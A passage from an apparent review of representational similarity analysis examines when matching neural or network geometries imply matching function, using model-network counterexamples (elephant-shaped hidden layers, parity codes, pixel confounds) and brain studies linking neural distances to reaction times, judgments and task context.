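Neighbourhoods can also leave out differences that matter to a reader. Lin and Kriegeskorte discuss images of stripes at evenly spaced orientations. The neural patterns for these images should form a closed loop, because turning the stripes by 180 degrees gives the same picture. Vertical and horizontal edges are especially common in natural scenes, and the brain may represent orientations near them more precisely by spacing their neural patterns further apart. With equal noise throughout, a reader would then be better at telling apart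 two orientations near the vertical than two equally different orientations near the diagonal. Only the distances would explain this difference, because the extra spacing leaves the loop's topology unchanged.

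## Model networks in which geometry and function come apart

Nobody knows exactly what a given brain area computes, so we can't check whether two areas with similar RDMs also do similar things. We can check this in a small artificial network, because the experimenter chooses the task and can read every weight. In some of these networks, geometry is clearly a poor guide to function. These networks also give us reason to expect geometry to be a better guide in systems with noisy connections.

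Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call two networks functionally similar if their outputs are similar, and representationally similar if the activity in their inner layers is similar. Outputs are easier to compare because each one has a fixed meaning. If one network is certain that a picture shows a cat and another is certain that it shows a dog, they disagree, even though a measure that ignores the order of the units could rate their outputs as identical. They point out that networks with different outputs must also differ in some inner layer, unless the last layer explains the whole difference, but networks with similar outputs may have quite different inner activity. RSA can miss even inner differences that affect the outputs, because rotating a layer's patterns can break a network without changing the RDM.

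### An elephant in the hidden layer

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed one of the simplest networks with a hidden layer. It multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get the hidden pattern h = W₁x, then multiplies h by a second matrix W₂ to get the output. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise the squared difference between the outputs and their targets. The network's function depends only on the product W₂W₁, but its hidden geometry depends only on W₁ and the inputs.

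Many pairs of matrices have the same product. We can stretch or rotate the hidden patterns and undo the change in the readout. Less obviously, the hidden patterns can also carry information that the readout cancels out. Suppose an object's colour is irrelevant to the task, and one hidden unit encodes the category plus the colour while another encodes the colour alone. Two objects in category 1 with colours 0 and 10 have hidden patterns (1, 0) and (11, 10), which are 14.1 apart. A readout that subtracts the second unit from the first gives 1 for both, so colour has no effect on the output even though it dominates the distances between hidden patterns.

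Braun and colleagues derived a formula for every pair of matrices that reaches the lowest possible training error. The formula holds regardless of how the training data is structured or how the network learned, as long as the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers.

To illustrate how much freedom this leaves, they used a task with 16 items arranged in a hierarchy. The network received a random pattern for each item, such as a pea, and had to report through 31 outputs whether the item was alive, a plant, furry and so on. They then chose weights so that the hidden activity looks like an elephant when laid out as a grid, with a row for each of the 16 hidden units and a column for each of the 16 items. The network still has the lowest possible error. This is possible because, as long as none of the 16 hidden activity patterns is a weighted sum of the others,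 some set of readout weights can turn them into any outputs we like. The layer's RDM therefore has plenty of structure that comes from the elephant rather than the hierarchy.

RSA performs badly on networks with this much freedom. Braun and colleagues let networks move at random among equally good solutions to small tasks and compared their hidden layers along the way. The correlation between two networks' RDMs varied unpredictably, whether or not they computed the same function. Linear regression, another common method, predicts one network's hidden activity from another's. Its scores depended more on which kind of solution each network had than on whether their functions matched.

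### When the task fixes the geometry

A network can keep the elephant even if it also has to do well on new data, because the new data only constrain how the whole network responds to input directions that the training inputs never covered. Noise in the inputs doesn't rule out the elephant either. The error it causes depends only on the product W₂W₁, so it is the same for any two networks with the same product, even if their hidden layers differ.

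Noise in the weights is different. The network multiplies an error in a readout weight by the activity of the hidden unit that it reads, and an error in a first-layer weight by the readout weights that follow. With suitably scaled noise, Braun and colleagues show that the expected error is, apart from a constant, proportional to

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains all the training inputs. The first term is the total squared activity of the hidden layer, and the second is the total squared size of the readout weights.

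For example, the earlier unit gives the same output whether its incoming and outgoing weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input produces an average squared error of 0.01 in both cases. Adding the same amount of noise to each weight instead produces an error, for an input of 1, of 0.02 with the first pair of weights and 1.00 with the second.

Minimising the sum of the two terms involves a trade-off. Patterns that are far apart require more hidden activity, but patterns that are close together require larger readout weights to produce the same difference in output. The best compromise separates patterns where the outputs have to differ. Braun and colleagues prove that all the networks that achieve it have the same hidden patterns up to a rotation, and therefore the same RDM. If none of the inputs is a weighted sum of the others, their formula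 reduces to

K² = YᵀY,

where K is the table of inner products between the hidden patterns and YᵀY is the table of inner products between the targets.

Suppose the cat, the dog and the truck each have their own input unit, and the outputs are "animal", "cat", "dog" and "truck". In the network that best resists noise in its weights, the representations of the cat and the dog are 1.41 apart, and each is 1.54 from that of the truck. If we remove the "cat" and "dog" outputs, so that the network only has to tell animals from trucks, the distance between the cat and the dog falls to 0, and their distance from the truck to 1.31. Without noise in the weights, the cat and the dog could stay any distance apart.

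So if a network has minimised the effect of noise in its weights, we can use the equation to work out which items have similar outputs from the lengths of the hidden patterns and the angles between them. Synapses, the connections between neurons, fluctuate in strength, so brains may be under similar pressure to limit the effect of noise. If evolution or learning has made two brains robust to these fluctuations, a match between their geometries is better evidence that they do similar things than a match between two arbitrary networks would be.

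The advantage of the unit with two weights of 1 over the unit with weights of 10 and 0.1 depends partly on the noise. The proof assumes that the noise is the same size for large and small weights. If it grew in proportion to the weight, the two units would do equally well, and stretching the code along one unit's axis would not reduce robustness to noise. Braun and colleagues themselves describe robustness to noise in the weights as "an inductive bias rather than a general principle".

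| What the network minimises besides its training error | Do the training data fix the RDM? |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | No |
| Error on new data | No |
| Error due to noise in the inputs | No |
| Error due to noise in the weights | Yes, and it follows the targets |
| Total squared size of all the weights | Yes, but it mixes the targets with the inputs |

The last row matters because many training methods penalise large weights. It also means that two networks can compute the same function and still not match perfectly under RSA, even when the data fully determine each network's geometry.

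Braun and colleagues found that a nonlinear network's representations can also vary without changing its predictions. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLUs to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small weights, and its RDM reflected the digit classes. They then changed its hidden activity for 1,024 training images so that it formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit the same for every image in the training set.

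They also altered trained networks without changing any output, for example by adding hidden units with no outgoing connections, which can change the RDM a great deal. Noise in the weights then harmed the altered networks more than the originals. It did less harm to networks altered by copying each hidden unit and halving its outgoing weights than to the other altered networks, because some of the noise averaged out.

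### Equal accuracy, unequal distances

Mismatches between geometry and function also arise in ordinary training, without the deliberate search that produced the elephants. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was parity, which is whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The networks learned both perfectly, including on new data, and had a separate output for each, so the two features had the same role once computed.

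The last hidden layer nevertheless represented them very unequally. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the same experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance in the layer's activity and the hard feature only about 5 percent. If one feature explains ten times as much variance as another, the average patterns for its two values are about three times as far apart. An RDM of this layer would therefore mostly show the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two dimensions with the most variance, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four dimensions.

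The small distances were still causally important. Adding or subtracting the average difference between "odd" and "even" patterns from a hidden pattern could flip the network's answer about parity for every test item without changing its answer about the easy feature. Flipping the parity answer took a smaller change to the hidden pattern than flipping the easy-feature answer did. So the output stage was more sensitive in the direction where the patterns were closer together, as it had to be to produce equally clear answers about both features.

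Learning order explains part of the gap. The networks learned the easy feature almost at once, and its share of the variance kept growing long afterward, especially while they were learning the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but it closed only when they also counted activity related to any combination of the four inputs, rather than just to parity.

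They made this further adjustment because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. The simplest case is parity for two inputs, where the output should be 1 if exactly one input is on. One network might have a hidden unit for "at least one" and another for "both", and subtract the second from the first. Another network might have a unit for "only the first" and another for "only the second", and add them.

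| Inputs that are on | Hidden pattern, first network | Hidden pattern, second network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Only the first | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Only the second | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the first network, "only the first" and "only the second" have the same pattern, while "neither" and "both" are the furthest apart. In the second network, these two pairs are swapped. All the other distances are 1 in both networks, so the rank correlation between the two RDMs is −1, even though the networks give the same answer to every input. No rotation or stretching turns one code into the other, because each network gives the same pattern to two inputs that the other separates.

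Lampinen and colleagues found milder versions of this when they used RSA to compare networks trained on different pairs of features. Some networks that computed two hard features looked more similar to networks that computed only easy features than to other networks that computed the same two hard features. A network that computed one easy and one hard feature looked very similar to a network trained only on the easy feature, and very different from a network trained only on the hard feature.

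This creates a problem for a common way of judging models of the brain. Researchers often estimate the best score a model could achieve, called the noise ceiling, from how well different people's brains match each other. But Lampinen and colleagues describe networks trained on easy features that couldn't do the hard tasks, yet matched the networks trained on hard features better than the hard-feature networks matched each other. If brains differ in how they compute hard features, a model could reach the noise ceiling without computing those features.

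Although the unequal distances are a poor guide to how well the original network uses each feature, they help predict which feature a new classifier will learn to use. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden patterns of trained networks, with labels that the easy and the hard feature predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. We would expect this from gradient descent, because it changes the output faster in directions where the patterns vary more.

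Other details of training also affected the distances. Networks represented a feature more weakly if it was present in 10 percent of the training data rather than 50 percent. In transformers that reported several features one after another, the earlier ones usually explained more of the variance. The direction of the bias also varied. In one experiment, image networks with shortcut connections between layers represented shape much more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. In small networks trained with Adam, randomly switching off a moderate share of the units during training produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. Because the biases vary in this way, it is difficult to correct an RDM for them without already knowing what the network computes.

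### Different features, the same geometry

Geometries can also match when two systems respond to different things in the stimuli. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, begin with two systems that represent objects described by two numbers. The similarity between the patterns for two objects depends on the straight-line distance between the objects in one system, and only on the angle between them, measured from the origin, in the other. If birds cluster around (1, 8) and bicycles around (8, 1), the two centres are 9.9 apart and the angle between them is 76 degrees, so both systems separate the categories and their geometries are highly correlated. If the categories are instead dogs, clustered around (1, 1), and aeroplanes, around (8, 8), the centres are still 9.9 apart but the angle between them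 is zero. The angle-based system then fails to separate the categories, and the correlation is low.

Dujmović and colleagues then produced the same effect in image-recognition networks. They trained one network on ordinary photographs in ten categories and another on the same photographs with a single pixel added to each, in a position that depended on the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated with the distances between the categories in the first network. The second network learned to rely entirely on the pixel. It classified pictures perfectly when the pixel was there and performed close to chance when it wasn't, whereas the first network ignored the pixel.

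When both networks saw pictures with the pixel, their RDMs matched almost as well as those of two normally trained networks. The match was much worse without the pixel, or when the pixels' positions did not follow the first network's geometry.

The method also worked with brain recordings. Dujmović and colleagues took the responses of macaque IT cortex to 3,200 pictures from eight categories. They then added a small patch to the pictures, placing it according to the distances between the categories in IT. A network that relied on the patch matched the monkeys' geometry as well as a network trained on the unaltered pictures did.

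A confound in real pictures may be unlikely to copy the geometry of IT so closely, so the researchers also placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of the categories, without consulting the brain data. Pixels for animals and people were close together, for example, and further from those for inanimate objects. In this test, which used responses from human IT, the network that relied on the pixels again matched IT as well as a normally trained network did, and much better than networks trained with randomly placed pixels. Features of real pictures could follow the same hierarchy, since dogs and cats resemble each other more than either resembles an aeroplane in shape, colour and texture.

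These experiments undermine the inference from matching RDMs to matching features or mechanisms more than they undermine claims about what a later stage could do with the patterns. As long as the pixel is present, a later stage could easily decode the category from either network, and the distances correctly suggest which categories it would be most likely to confuse. The two networks differ in what they extract from the picture, which the RDM cannot show. To find that difference, the experimenter has to separate the features. This is easy for someone who added the pixel, but in a set of natural photographs the confound may be unknown and may run through every picture, in which case testing on held-out pictures from the same set would not reveal it.

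### Does a close match guarantee similar function?

Braun and colleagues conclude that networks can have the same representations and different functions. This seems to contradict Almudévar and Ortega's result that representational similarity implies functional similarity (though not the reverse), but the two papers mean different things by "function".

Suppose two networks have the same hidden patterns for the cat, the dog and the truck, but one has a readout that separates animals from non-animals and the other has a readout that separates cats from everything else. Braun and colleagues count each network's readout as part of its function, so by their definition the two functions differ. Almudévar and Ortega call two layers functionally similar for a given task if the best possible readout would do equally well with either. By that definition, the two hidden layers are functionally similar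 for both tasks because their patterns are identical.

Almudévar and Ortega measured functional similarity by stitching. They trained a translation that fed the first network's patterns into the second network, then divided the second network's accuracy on these translated patterns by its accuracy on its own patterns. The second network's output stage stayed fixed, but training a translation in front of it has much the same effect as refitting that stage. For example, if the patterns were rotated, the trained translation would reverse the rotation and the score would still be perfect.

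Most of the conflict disappears once we ask whether the reader is refitted or each system keeps its own. If the reader is refitted, functional similarity depends on what someone could extract from the patterns, and an exact match in geometry guarantees it. If each system keeps its own reader, functional similarity depends on what the system does, and an exact match in geometry does not guarantee it. Both papers agree that systems with different geometries can have the same function, as the two networks that compute parity do.

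Almudévar and Ortega also tested their claim on 58 image-recognition networks, making 12,459 comparisons between layers. They measured representational similarity by how much of the variance in each layer they could reconstruct from the other, using the lower of the two values. As this value approached 1, so did the probability that the stitched network kept at least 95 percent of its accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity also kept their accuracy when stitched. RSA scores tracked the reconstruction measure closely among fully connected networks (R² = 0.91), so the finding probably applies roughly to RSA as well.

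But the guarantee holds only for an exact match. Suppose two layers are identical except that one lacks a feature that explains 5 percent of the other's variance, as parity did in the network that learned an easy and a hard feature. We can reconstruct 95 percent of the richer layer's variance from the poorer one, so the similarity score is 0.95. Yet a reader can report parity perfectly from the richer layer and can only guess from the poorer one. Almudévar and Ortega's experiments were unlikely to reveal such failures, because they only compared networks trained on the same dataset, which had all learned features useful for similar tasks.

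The functional similarity of two layers also depends on how fine the task is. Almudévar and Ortega used pictures in 100 narrow categories grouped into 20 broad ones. They found that pairs of layers were at least as interchangeable for the broad categories as for the narrow ones, with rare exceptions that they attribute to noise in training the translations. Two layers can therefore both be adequate for recognising trees even if one is inadequate for telling an oak from a maple.

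### From possible to common

One counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, even if it doesn't come from a brain. The two small parity networks are a counterexample to the claim that systems with the same function must have similar RDMs, and the pixel networks are one to the claim that systems with similar RDMs must respond to the same features.

Lampinen and colleagues give a more extreme example from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer carry out any computation on encrypted data without decrypting them. The encrypted patterns are designed to hide what they stand for, so an observer without the key would find no useful geometry in them at any step. But such computation is usually too slow to be practical, which suggests that ordinary limits on time and resources push learning systems towards simpler codes.

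Counterexamples don't show how often a match or mismatch in geometry would mislead us about systems we didn't design. Braun and colleagues show that a network has a huge range of equally accurate solutions, but learning doesn't arrive at one at random. Their digit network developed an RDM that reflected the task when they trained it from small weights, and they had to search deliberately for the elephant solutions. They also cite evidence that gradient descent tends to find solutions that are simple in certain respects, even without an explicit penalty on large weights. If learning in brains has a similar tendency, most of the strange solutions may never occur.

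Lampinen and colleagues provide better evidence about how often geometry and function diverge, because their networks learned by standard methods. The bias towards easy features appeared across random starting weights and in several, but not all, of the kinds of network they tested. However, the tasks were artificial, and a brain learns in other ways and has to limit its energy use. We can expect some features to take up more of the geometry than their importance warrants, but we can't assume that the tenfold difference in these networks also holds in a monkey's visual cortex.

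The pixel experiments provide the least evidence about how often confounds produce high RSA scores in practice. Dujmović and colleagues write that the error of inferring a shared mechanism from a high RSA score is "not just possible but also probable", but they later acknowledge that their findings don't establish whether existing datasets contain such confounds. They suggest removing possible confounds from those datasets one at a time and checking whether the earlier matches between networks and brains remain. This would measure how common the problem is, but it would be slow, because natural photographs contain an enormous number of features that could be responsible, alone or in combination.

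## Recordings from brains: geometry, task and behaviour

Nobody can read the weights of a whole brain area, so researchers who record from brains look at behaviour for signs that neural distances matter. They check whether people judge two things alike when their neural patterns are close, whether people decide faster when a pattern lies further from a category boundary, and whether the geometry changes with the task. None of these observations tests causal sensitivity directly, because the experimenter never changes a distance. But some would be quite surprising if later processing did not depend on the geometry.

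### Judged similarity

Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, compared fMRI patterns with people's judgments of how similar objects were. Objects with similar patterns in human IT tended to look similar to people. IT patterns explained the judgments better than patterns in early visual cortex or other regions along the same visual pathway, and better than a range of computational models. But people's judgments separated humans from other animals more sharply than IT patterns did.

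A correlation of this kind may reflect only the largest divisions among the stimuli. If an area merely grouped all the animals together and all the tools together, its RDM would correlate well with the judgments, because people also find animals more like each other than like tools. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* suggests that this is a serious possibility. It finds that the inner layers of image networks explain 16 people's judgments of 92 object pictures no better than models built from category labels do. A match among the animals alone would be more informative, because the division between animals and tools could not produce it.

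Overlap between the pictures themselves is easier to rule out as an explanation. *Examining Similarity Structure*, a review of fMRI work, describes an experiment with unfamiliar shapes. The similarity between patterns in the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a region that responds strongly to objects, matched how similar the shapes looked to people more closely than it matched their pixel-by-pixel similarity.

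Neural distances can also match distances in physical space. Sulpizio, Committeri and Galati (2014), in *Distributed cognitive maps reflecting real distances between places and views*, had 16 people memorise a virtual living room and then showed them 32 snapshots of it during fMRI. In the hippocampus, snapshots taken from nearby places produced more similar patterns, and so did snapshots facing nearby parts of the room. But the participants only had to press a button when a picture showed the familiar room rather than an altered version. They could do this without comparing any two places, so the experiment doesn't show whether their brains used this correspondence between neural and physical distance.

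### Distance from a category boundary

People seldom have to rate similarities outside experiments, but they often have to decide quickly what something is. Ritchie and Carlson (2016), in *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics*, explain how neural distances could predict the speed of such decisions. The experimenter fits a linear decoder that separates two categories. If the decoder has weights w and cut-off c, a pattern h lies at a distance of

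|w · h − c| / ‖w‖

from the boundary between them. In signal detection theory, a standard model of how people make decisions from noisy evidence, evidence near the boundary is ambiguous, and ambiguous evidence takes longer to act on. Reaction times should therefore fall as this distance grows.

The reader that subtracts the second neuron's activity from the first's, with a cut-off at −2, has a boundary 3.54 from the cat and 2.12 from both the dog and the truck. If a person's brain used this boundary, they should recognise the cat as an animal faster than they recognise the dog as one, and take about as long to decide that the truck is not an animal as to decide that the dog is.

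In *Reaction time for object categorization is predicted by representational distance*, Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues tested the idea with existing fMRI data on 92 objects. They fitted a boundary between animate and inanimate objects in human IT, and a separate group of people judged as quickly as possible whether each object was animate. People answered faster for objects further from the boundary. Because the two groups were separate, a momentary lapse of attention could not have affected both the fMRI data and the reaction times. Properties of the pictures could still have influenced both. For example, an odd-looking animal might evoke a weak pattern in IT and also slow people down for some unrelated reason.

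Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson (2015), in *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization*, repeated the test with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and can track changes in activity over a few hundredths of a second. They analysed data from 29 people who saw 24 objects, each with a letter on top. In some blocks people judged whether the object was animate, and in others whether the letter was a vowel. In the object task, distance from the animacy boundary predicted reaction times at most of the time points from 60 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which was also when a decoder could first tell the categories apart.

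The letter task provided two controls. Distance from the animacy boundary did not predict how quickly people judged the letters, so distant objects didn't make people faster at everything. Distances measured during the letter task still predicted reaction times in the object task, so the effect didn't depend on people preparing an answer about animacy during the recording. The researchers also swapped the response buttons between runs so that the decoder couldn't rely on which finger a person was about to move.

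Animals and tools differ in shape as well as animacy. Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, separated the two by choosing 32 pictures so that each category included long, bar-like objects and round, blob-like ones. They scanned 15 people with fMRI, and combined each object's reaction time with how often people got it wrong. The average correlation between distance and this adjusted time, across objects within a category, was:

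| Task and region | Category | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Animacy, LOC | animate | −0.58 |
| Animacy, LOC | inanimate | −0.12 |
| Animacy, early visual cortex | animate | −0.13 |
| Shape, early visual cortex | blob-like | −0.32 |
| Shape, early visual cortex | bar-like | −0.17 |

The first value is large for a brain–behaviour correlation, and shape can't easily explain it. The second is a problem for the theory, which predicts an effect on both sides of the boundary. The measurements for inanimate objects were reliable enough to show a stronger relation if one existed. The earlier fMRI and MEG experiments had the same imbalance. One possible reason is that people look for signs of an animal and answer "inanimate" when they find none, so a hammer's distance from the boundary wouldn't matter. The value for animate objects in early visual cortex is small, but it is also a problem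 for the theory. The decoder could not detect animacy there, so the distances must have reflected something else that goes with slow answers.

The effect extends to scenes. In *Empirically Identifying and Computationally Modeling the Brain–Behavior Relationship for Human Scene Categorization* (Karapetian, Boyanova and colleagues, 2023), 30 people judged whether 60 scenes were natural or man-made while electrodes on their scalps recorded electrical activity (EEG). Distance correlated with reaction time between about 100 and 200 milliseconds after a scene appeared.

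These results concern the distance from a boundary, which is closer to a functional distance than to an entry in an RDM because it counts only differences in the direction that the decoder uses. If the cat's pattern moved from (4, 1) to (6, 3), its distance from the dog's would rise from 1.41 to 3.16, but its distance from the boundary would stay at 3.54 and the predicted reaction time would not change. So even a perfect correlation with reaction time would support the importance of only one direction in the space and leave the rest of the RDM untested.

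The correlation also doesn't show that the response to one stimulus depends on where another stimulus's pattern lies. A later stage could compute a weighted sum with fixed weights and respond faster when the sum is larger, without ever comparing the cat with the dog. The positions of earlier animals might have determined the weights during learning, as with the generalising reader, but reaction times in adults who already know what animals are can't be used to check this.

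### Information that only the experimenter decodes

Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, points out that machine-learning classifiers use any correlations that help them, whether or not later processes use them too. Some philosophers call the claim that whatever can be decoded from neural activity is represented there the "decoder's dictum", and argue that it is false.

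Relating distances to behaviour can help narrow down which decodable information the brain might use. In *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) decoded the category of a picture throughout the visual brain, but only some of those regions predicted how people categorised it. The prediction was strongest in the anterior part of ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain.

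The MEG experiment showed a similar gap between 160 and 180 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The decoder still distinguished animate from inanimate objects well, but the distances no longer predicted reaction times. The patterns for different animals had bunched together on the correct side of the boundary, which left little variation to explain why people responded faster to some animals than to others. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the brain might not be using the information at that moment. It might equally be using it to determine the category, with differences in speed arising earlier or later.

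Haupt, Graumann and colleagues (2024) made the clearest attempt to separate two decodable codes in the same people, in *The transformation of sensory to perceptual braille letter representations*. Their participants had been blind from birth or early in life. A device raised braille dots under the left or right index finger, so participants could read a letter without moving. Fifteen people did this during fMRI and 11 during EEG. In a separate experiment, 19 people rated how similar each pair of letters felt.

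Haupt and colleagues trained decoders to distinguish pairs of letters, such as B and V, and used the accuracy for each pair as the distance between the two letters. A decoder trained on brain activity from reading with one hand and tested on activity from reading with the other can succeed only if the patterns share something across hands. They called this shared information the perceptual code. They estimated the sensory code, which depends on the reading hand, by subtracting the accuracy across hands from the accuracy of a decoder trained and tested on the same hand.

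The sensory code appeared in areas that process touch, and the perceptual code mostly in areas that sighted people use for reading. LOC contained both. EEG detected the sensory code from 77 milliseconds after the letter appeared and the perceptual code from 184 milliseconds. The fMRI distances for the perceptual code correlated with the average ratings in early visual cortex, LOC, the visual word form area and the insula. Those for the sensory code did not correlate significantly with the ratings in any area, including LOC.

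This is better evidence than a match in one region would be, because the same letters and the same people produced both codes. Something that made B and V hard to tell apart in general would have tended to affect both. But the failure of the sensory code is less decisive than the success of the perceptual one, because subtracting one noisy accuracy from another produces a noisier number, which lowers any correlation. The sensory code may also matter to behaviour that the ratings didn't cover. For example, people can tell which finger a device has touched, and they couldn't do this using a code that didn't depend on the hand.

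Haupt and colleagues conclude that the perceptual code is "suitably formatted to guide behavior", which is a claim about how the patterns could be used. Singer, Karapetian and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior*, likewise state that what they call behavioural relevance does not imply a causal relationship.

### The same scenes in different tasks

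Singer and colleagues asked whether the task changes which part of the geometry predicts behaviour. They recorded fMRI while 29 people looked at 60 scenes and watched for a red cross. Other people had categorised the same scenes as natural or man-made, decided whether each belonged to a narrower category such as "beach", or ignored the scene and reported the colour of a cross in the middle.

Distances in early visual cortex and LOC predicted reaction times in both categorisation tasks. Distances in the parahippocampal place area, which responds strongly to scenes, predicted them in neither task (p = 0.49 and p = 0.30), although both kinds of category were decodable there. In a finer search across the visual cortex, the voxels that predicted reaction times were largely different for the two tasks. Only 13 percent of the voxels that predicted natural–man-made judgments also predicted the narrower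 ones. That overlap made up only 2 percent of the voxels that predicted the narrower judgments, because that set was about six times as large. These figures somewhat overstate the separation, because a voxel just below the significance threshold in one task is counted as not predicting it.

In part of the right occipital cortex, the relation was reversed, and scenes further from the natural–man-made boundary got slower responses. The correlations in the fixation task were roughly the opposite of those in the natural–man-made task. Singer and colleagues interpret these results as interference, in which a strong representation of the scene hinders a response that depends on something else. If so, a large distance can help performance in one task and impair it in another. They also found that the middle layers of image networks best accounted for the link between distance and reaction time,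 which suggests that the relevant differences were in features such as texture or layout more than in the category itself.

The people in the scanner weren't doing any of the three tasks, so the geometry of their neural representations could not have adapted to the tasks. The differences came from the behaviour and from which boundary the researchers fitted. We would expect this if different tasks rely on readers with different weights. One RDM may therefore match behaviour in one task but not in another, even if nothing changes in the brain area.

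### Geometry that changes with the task

In other experiments, the geometry itself changes. Flesch and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, showed people pictures of trees with varying numbers of leaves and branches. Only the leaves mattered in one context and only the branches in the other. The fMRI patterns were consistent with a geometry that preserves differences in the relevant feature and compresses differences in the irrelevant one, with the two tasks using directions at right angles. A bare tree and a leafy tree with the same branches would be far apart in the leaf context and close together in the branch context. Because the directions are at right angles, differences along the branch direction don't affect a readout along the leaf direction. Recordings from macaque prefrontal cortex also fitted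 this description.

Bernardi and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, looked for a geometry that would allow generalisation. They recorded from two monkeys that had learned how to respond to four images in each of two contexts. The context changed without a cue. Once the monkeys found that the correct response to one image had changed, they could adjust their responses to other images before getting feedback on them.

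Two images, A and B, each shown in contexts 1 and 2, give four patterns, and comparing two ways of arranging these patterns shows why geometry might help with this.

| | Square | Separate neurons |
|---|---|---|
| A in context 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| B in context 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| A in context 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| B in context 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

A decoder trained on all four patterns can identify the context in either arrangement. If we train it only on A in the square, it learns to use the second neuron, which also identifies the context for B. With separate neurons, it learns to compare the first neuron with the third, but both are silent for B, so it performs at chance there. The distances reflect this difference, since they are all 1.41 with separate neurons, while the square has sides of 1 and diagonals of 1.41. Rotating either arrangement would not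 change these results, because the decoder is trained after the rotation.

Bernardi and colleagues applied this test to the recordings, training decoders on some conditions and testing them on others. In the monkeys' hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, decoders for several variables, including the hidden context, generalised to conditions left out of training. The patterns also spread over enough dimensions for decoders to separate the conditions in many other ways. The geometry was therefore a compromise between generalisation and flexibility, which Ostojic and Fusi describe as being in tension.

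Courellis and colleagues (2024) connected this geometry more closely to success. In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, they recorded single neurons in 17 neurosurgical patients who did a similar task. Some patients learned, by trial and error or from the experimenters' explanation, that a change in one response implied changes in the others. In the hippocampus, the geometry that lets a decoder generalise across conditions appeared only in sessions where patients made this inference. The researchers did not find it in the other areas they recorded, including the amygdala and the medial frontal cortex.

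*Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli et al., 2025) describes how such codes might combine. Monkeys learned to switch between three tasks that shared some parts, such as judging colour or responding along the same axis. Each feature or action was carried by the same subspace, meaning a set of directions in the space of activity patterns, in every task that involved it. During a task, activity in the relevant sensory subspace led to activity in the relevant motor subspace. So the geometry for colour was available throughout, and the task determined which motor subspace received the colour information.

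If the distances between neural patterns change with the task while the pictures stay the same, the pictures' colours, textures and shapes can't explain the change. This strengthens the case that the brain uses the geometry. Most of the ways patterns could shift between contexts wouldn't make a decoder trained on one image work on another. So when the shift is of the kind that would help, and appears when people succeed at the task, it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

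But geometry could vary with task and behaviour in several ways even if the brain doesn't use the distances. Attending to leaves probably amplifies the responses to leaves, which would increase the distance between the patterns for leafy and bare trees wherever those responses travel, including areas that have no part in the decision. The patterns might also contain the decision itself. If a patient has already worked out which context applies, this knowledge could reach the hippocampus from elsewhere and push apart the patterns for the two contexts. The geometry would then accompany every successful inference because the inference produced it. Courellis and colleagues' finding that verbal instruction leads to a similar geometry is compatible with the geometry coming either before or after the inference.

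### Large distances that don't move the muscles

Kaufman and colleagues (2014) found in *Cortical activity in the null space* that two patterns of activity in motor cortex can be far apart without producing different muscle activity. They recorded from the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys that saw where to reach but had to wait for a signal before moving. During the wait, activity differed between upcoming reaches, although the monkeys held still.

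The researchers estimated muscle activity during the movement as weighted sums of neural activity. They reduced the neural activity to six main dimensions and the muscle activity to three, which left three neural dimensions that affected the predicted muscle activity and three that did not. While the monkeys waited, most of the differences in neural activity between upcoming reaches lay in the three dimensions with no effect. The changes in different neurons largely cancelled out in the weighted sums, much as the patterns for the cat, the dog and the truck all give the same total when their five spikes are added up.

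An RDM of motor cortex during the wait would therefore show large distances between the patterns for different reaches, even though those differences had no immediate effect on the muscles. The differences probably still mattered, since preparation affects the movement that follows, and activity moves into the dimensions that drive the muscles once the monkey starts to reach. So the functional distance between two patterns can depend on how long we wait before measuring the effect. Muscles are an unusually convenient downstream target to study because experimenters can record from them directly. For IT or the hippocampus, we rarely know which downstream areas to look at, let alone how those areas weight their inputs.

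### Noise that looks like distance

Some apparent geometry comes from the measurements. Suppose that two stimuli have a true difference of δ between their patterns, and that the measured difference is δ + ε, where ε is noise that averages zero. The expected squared distance is then

‖δ‖² + E‖ε‖²,

where E means the average over repetitions of the experiment. The second term is never negative, so noise makes patterns look further apart than they are, and two identical patterns look different.

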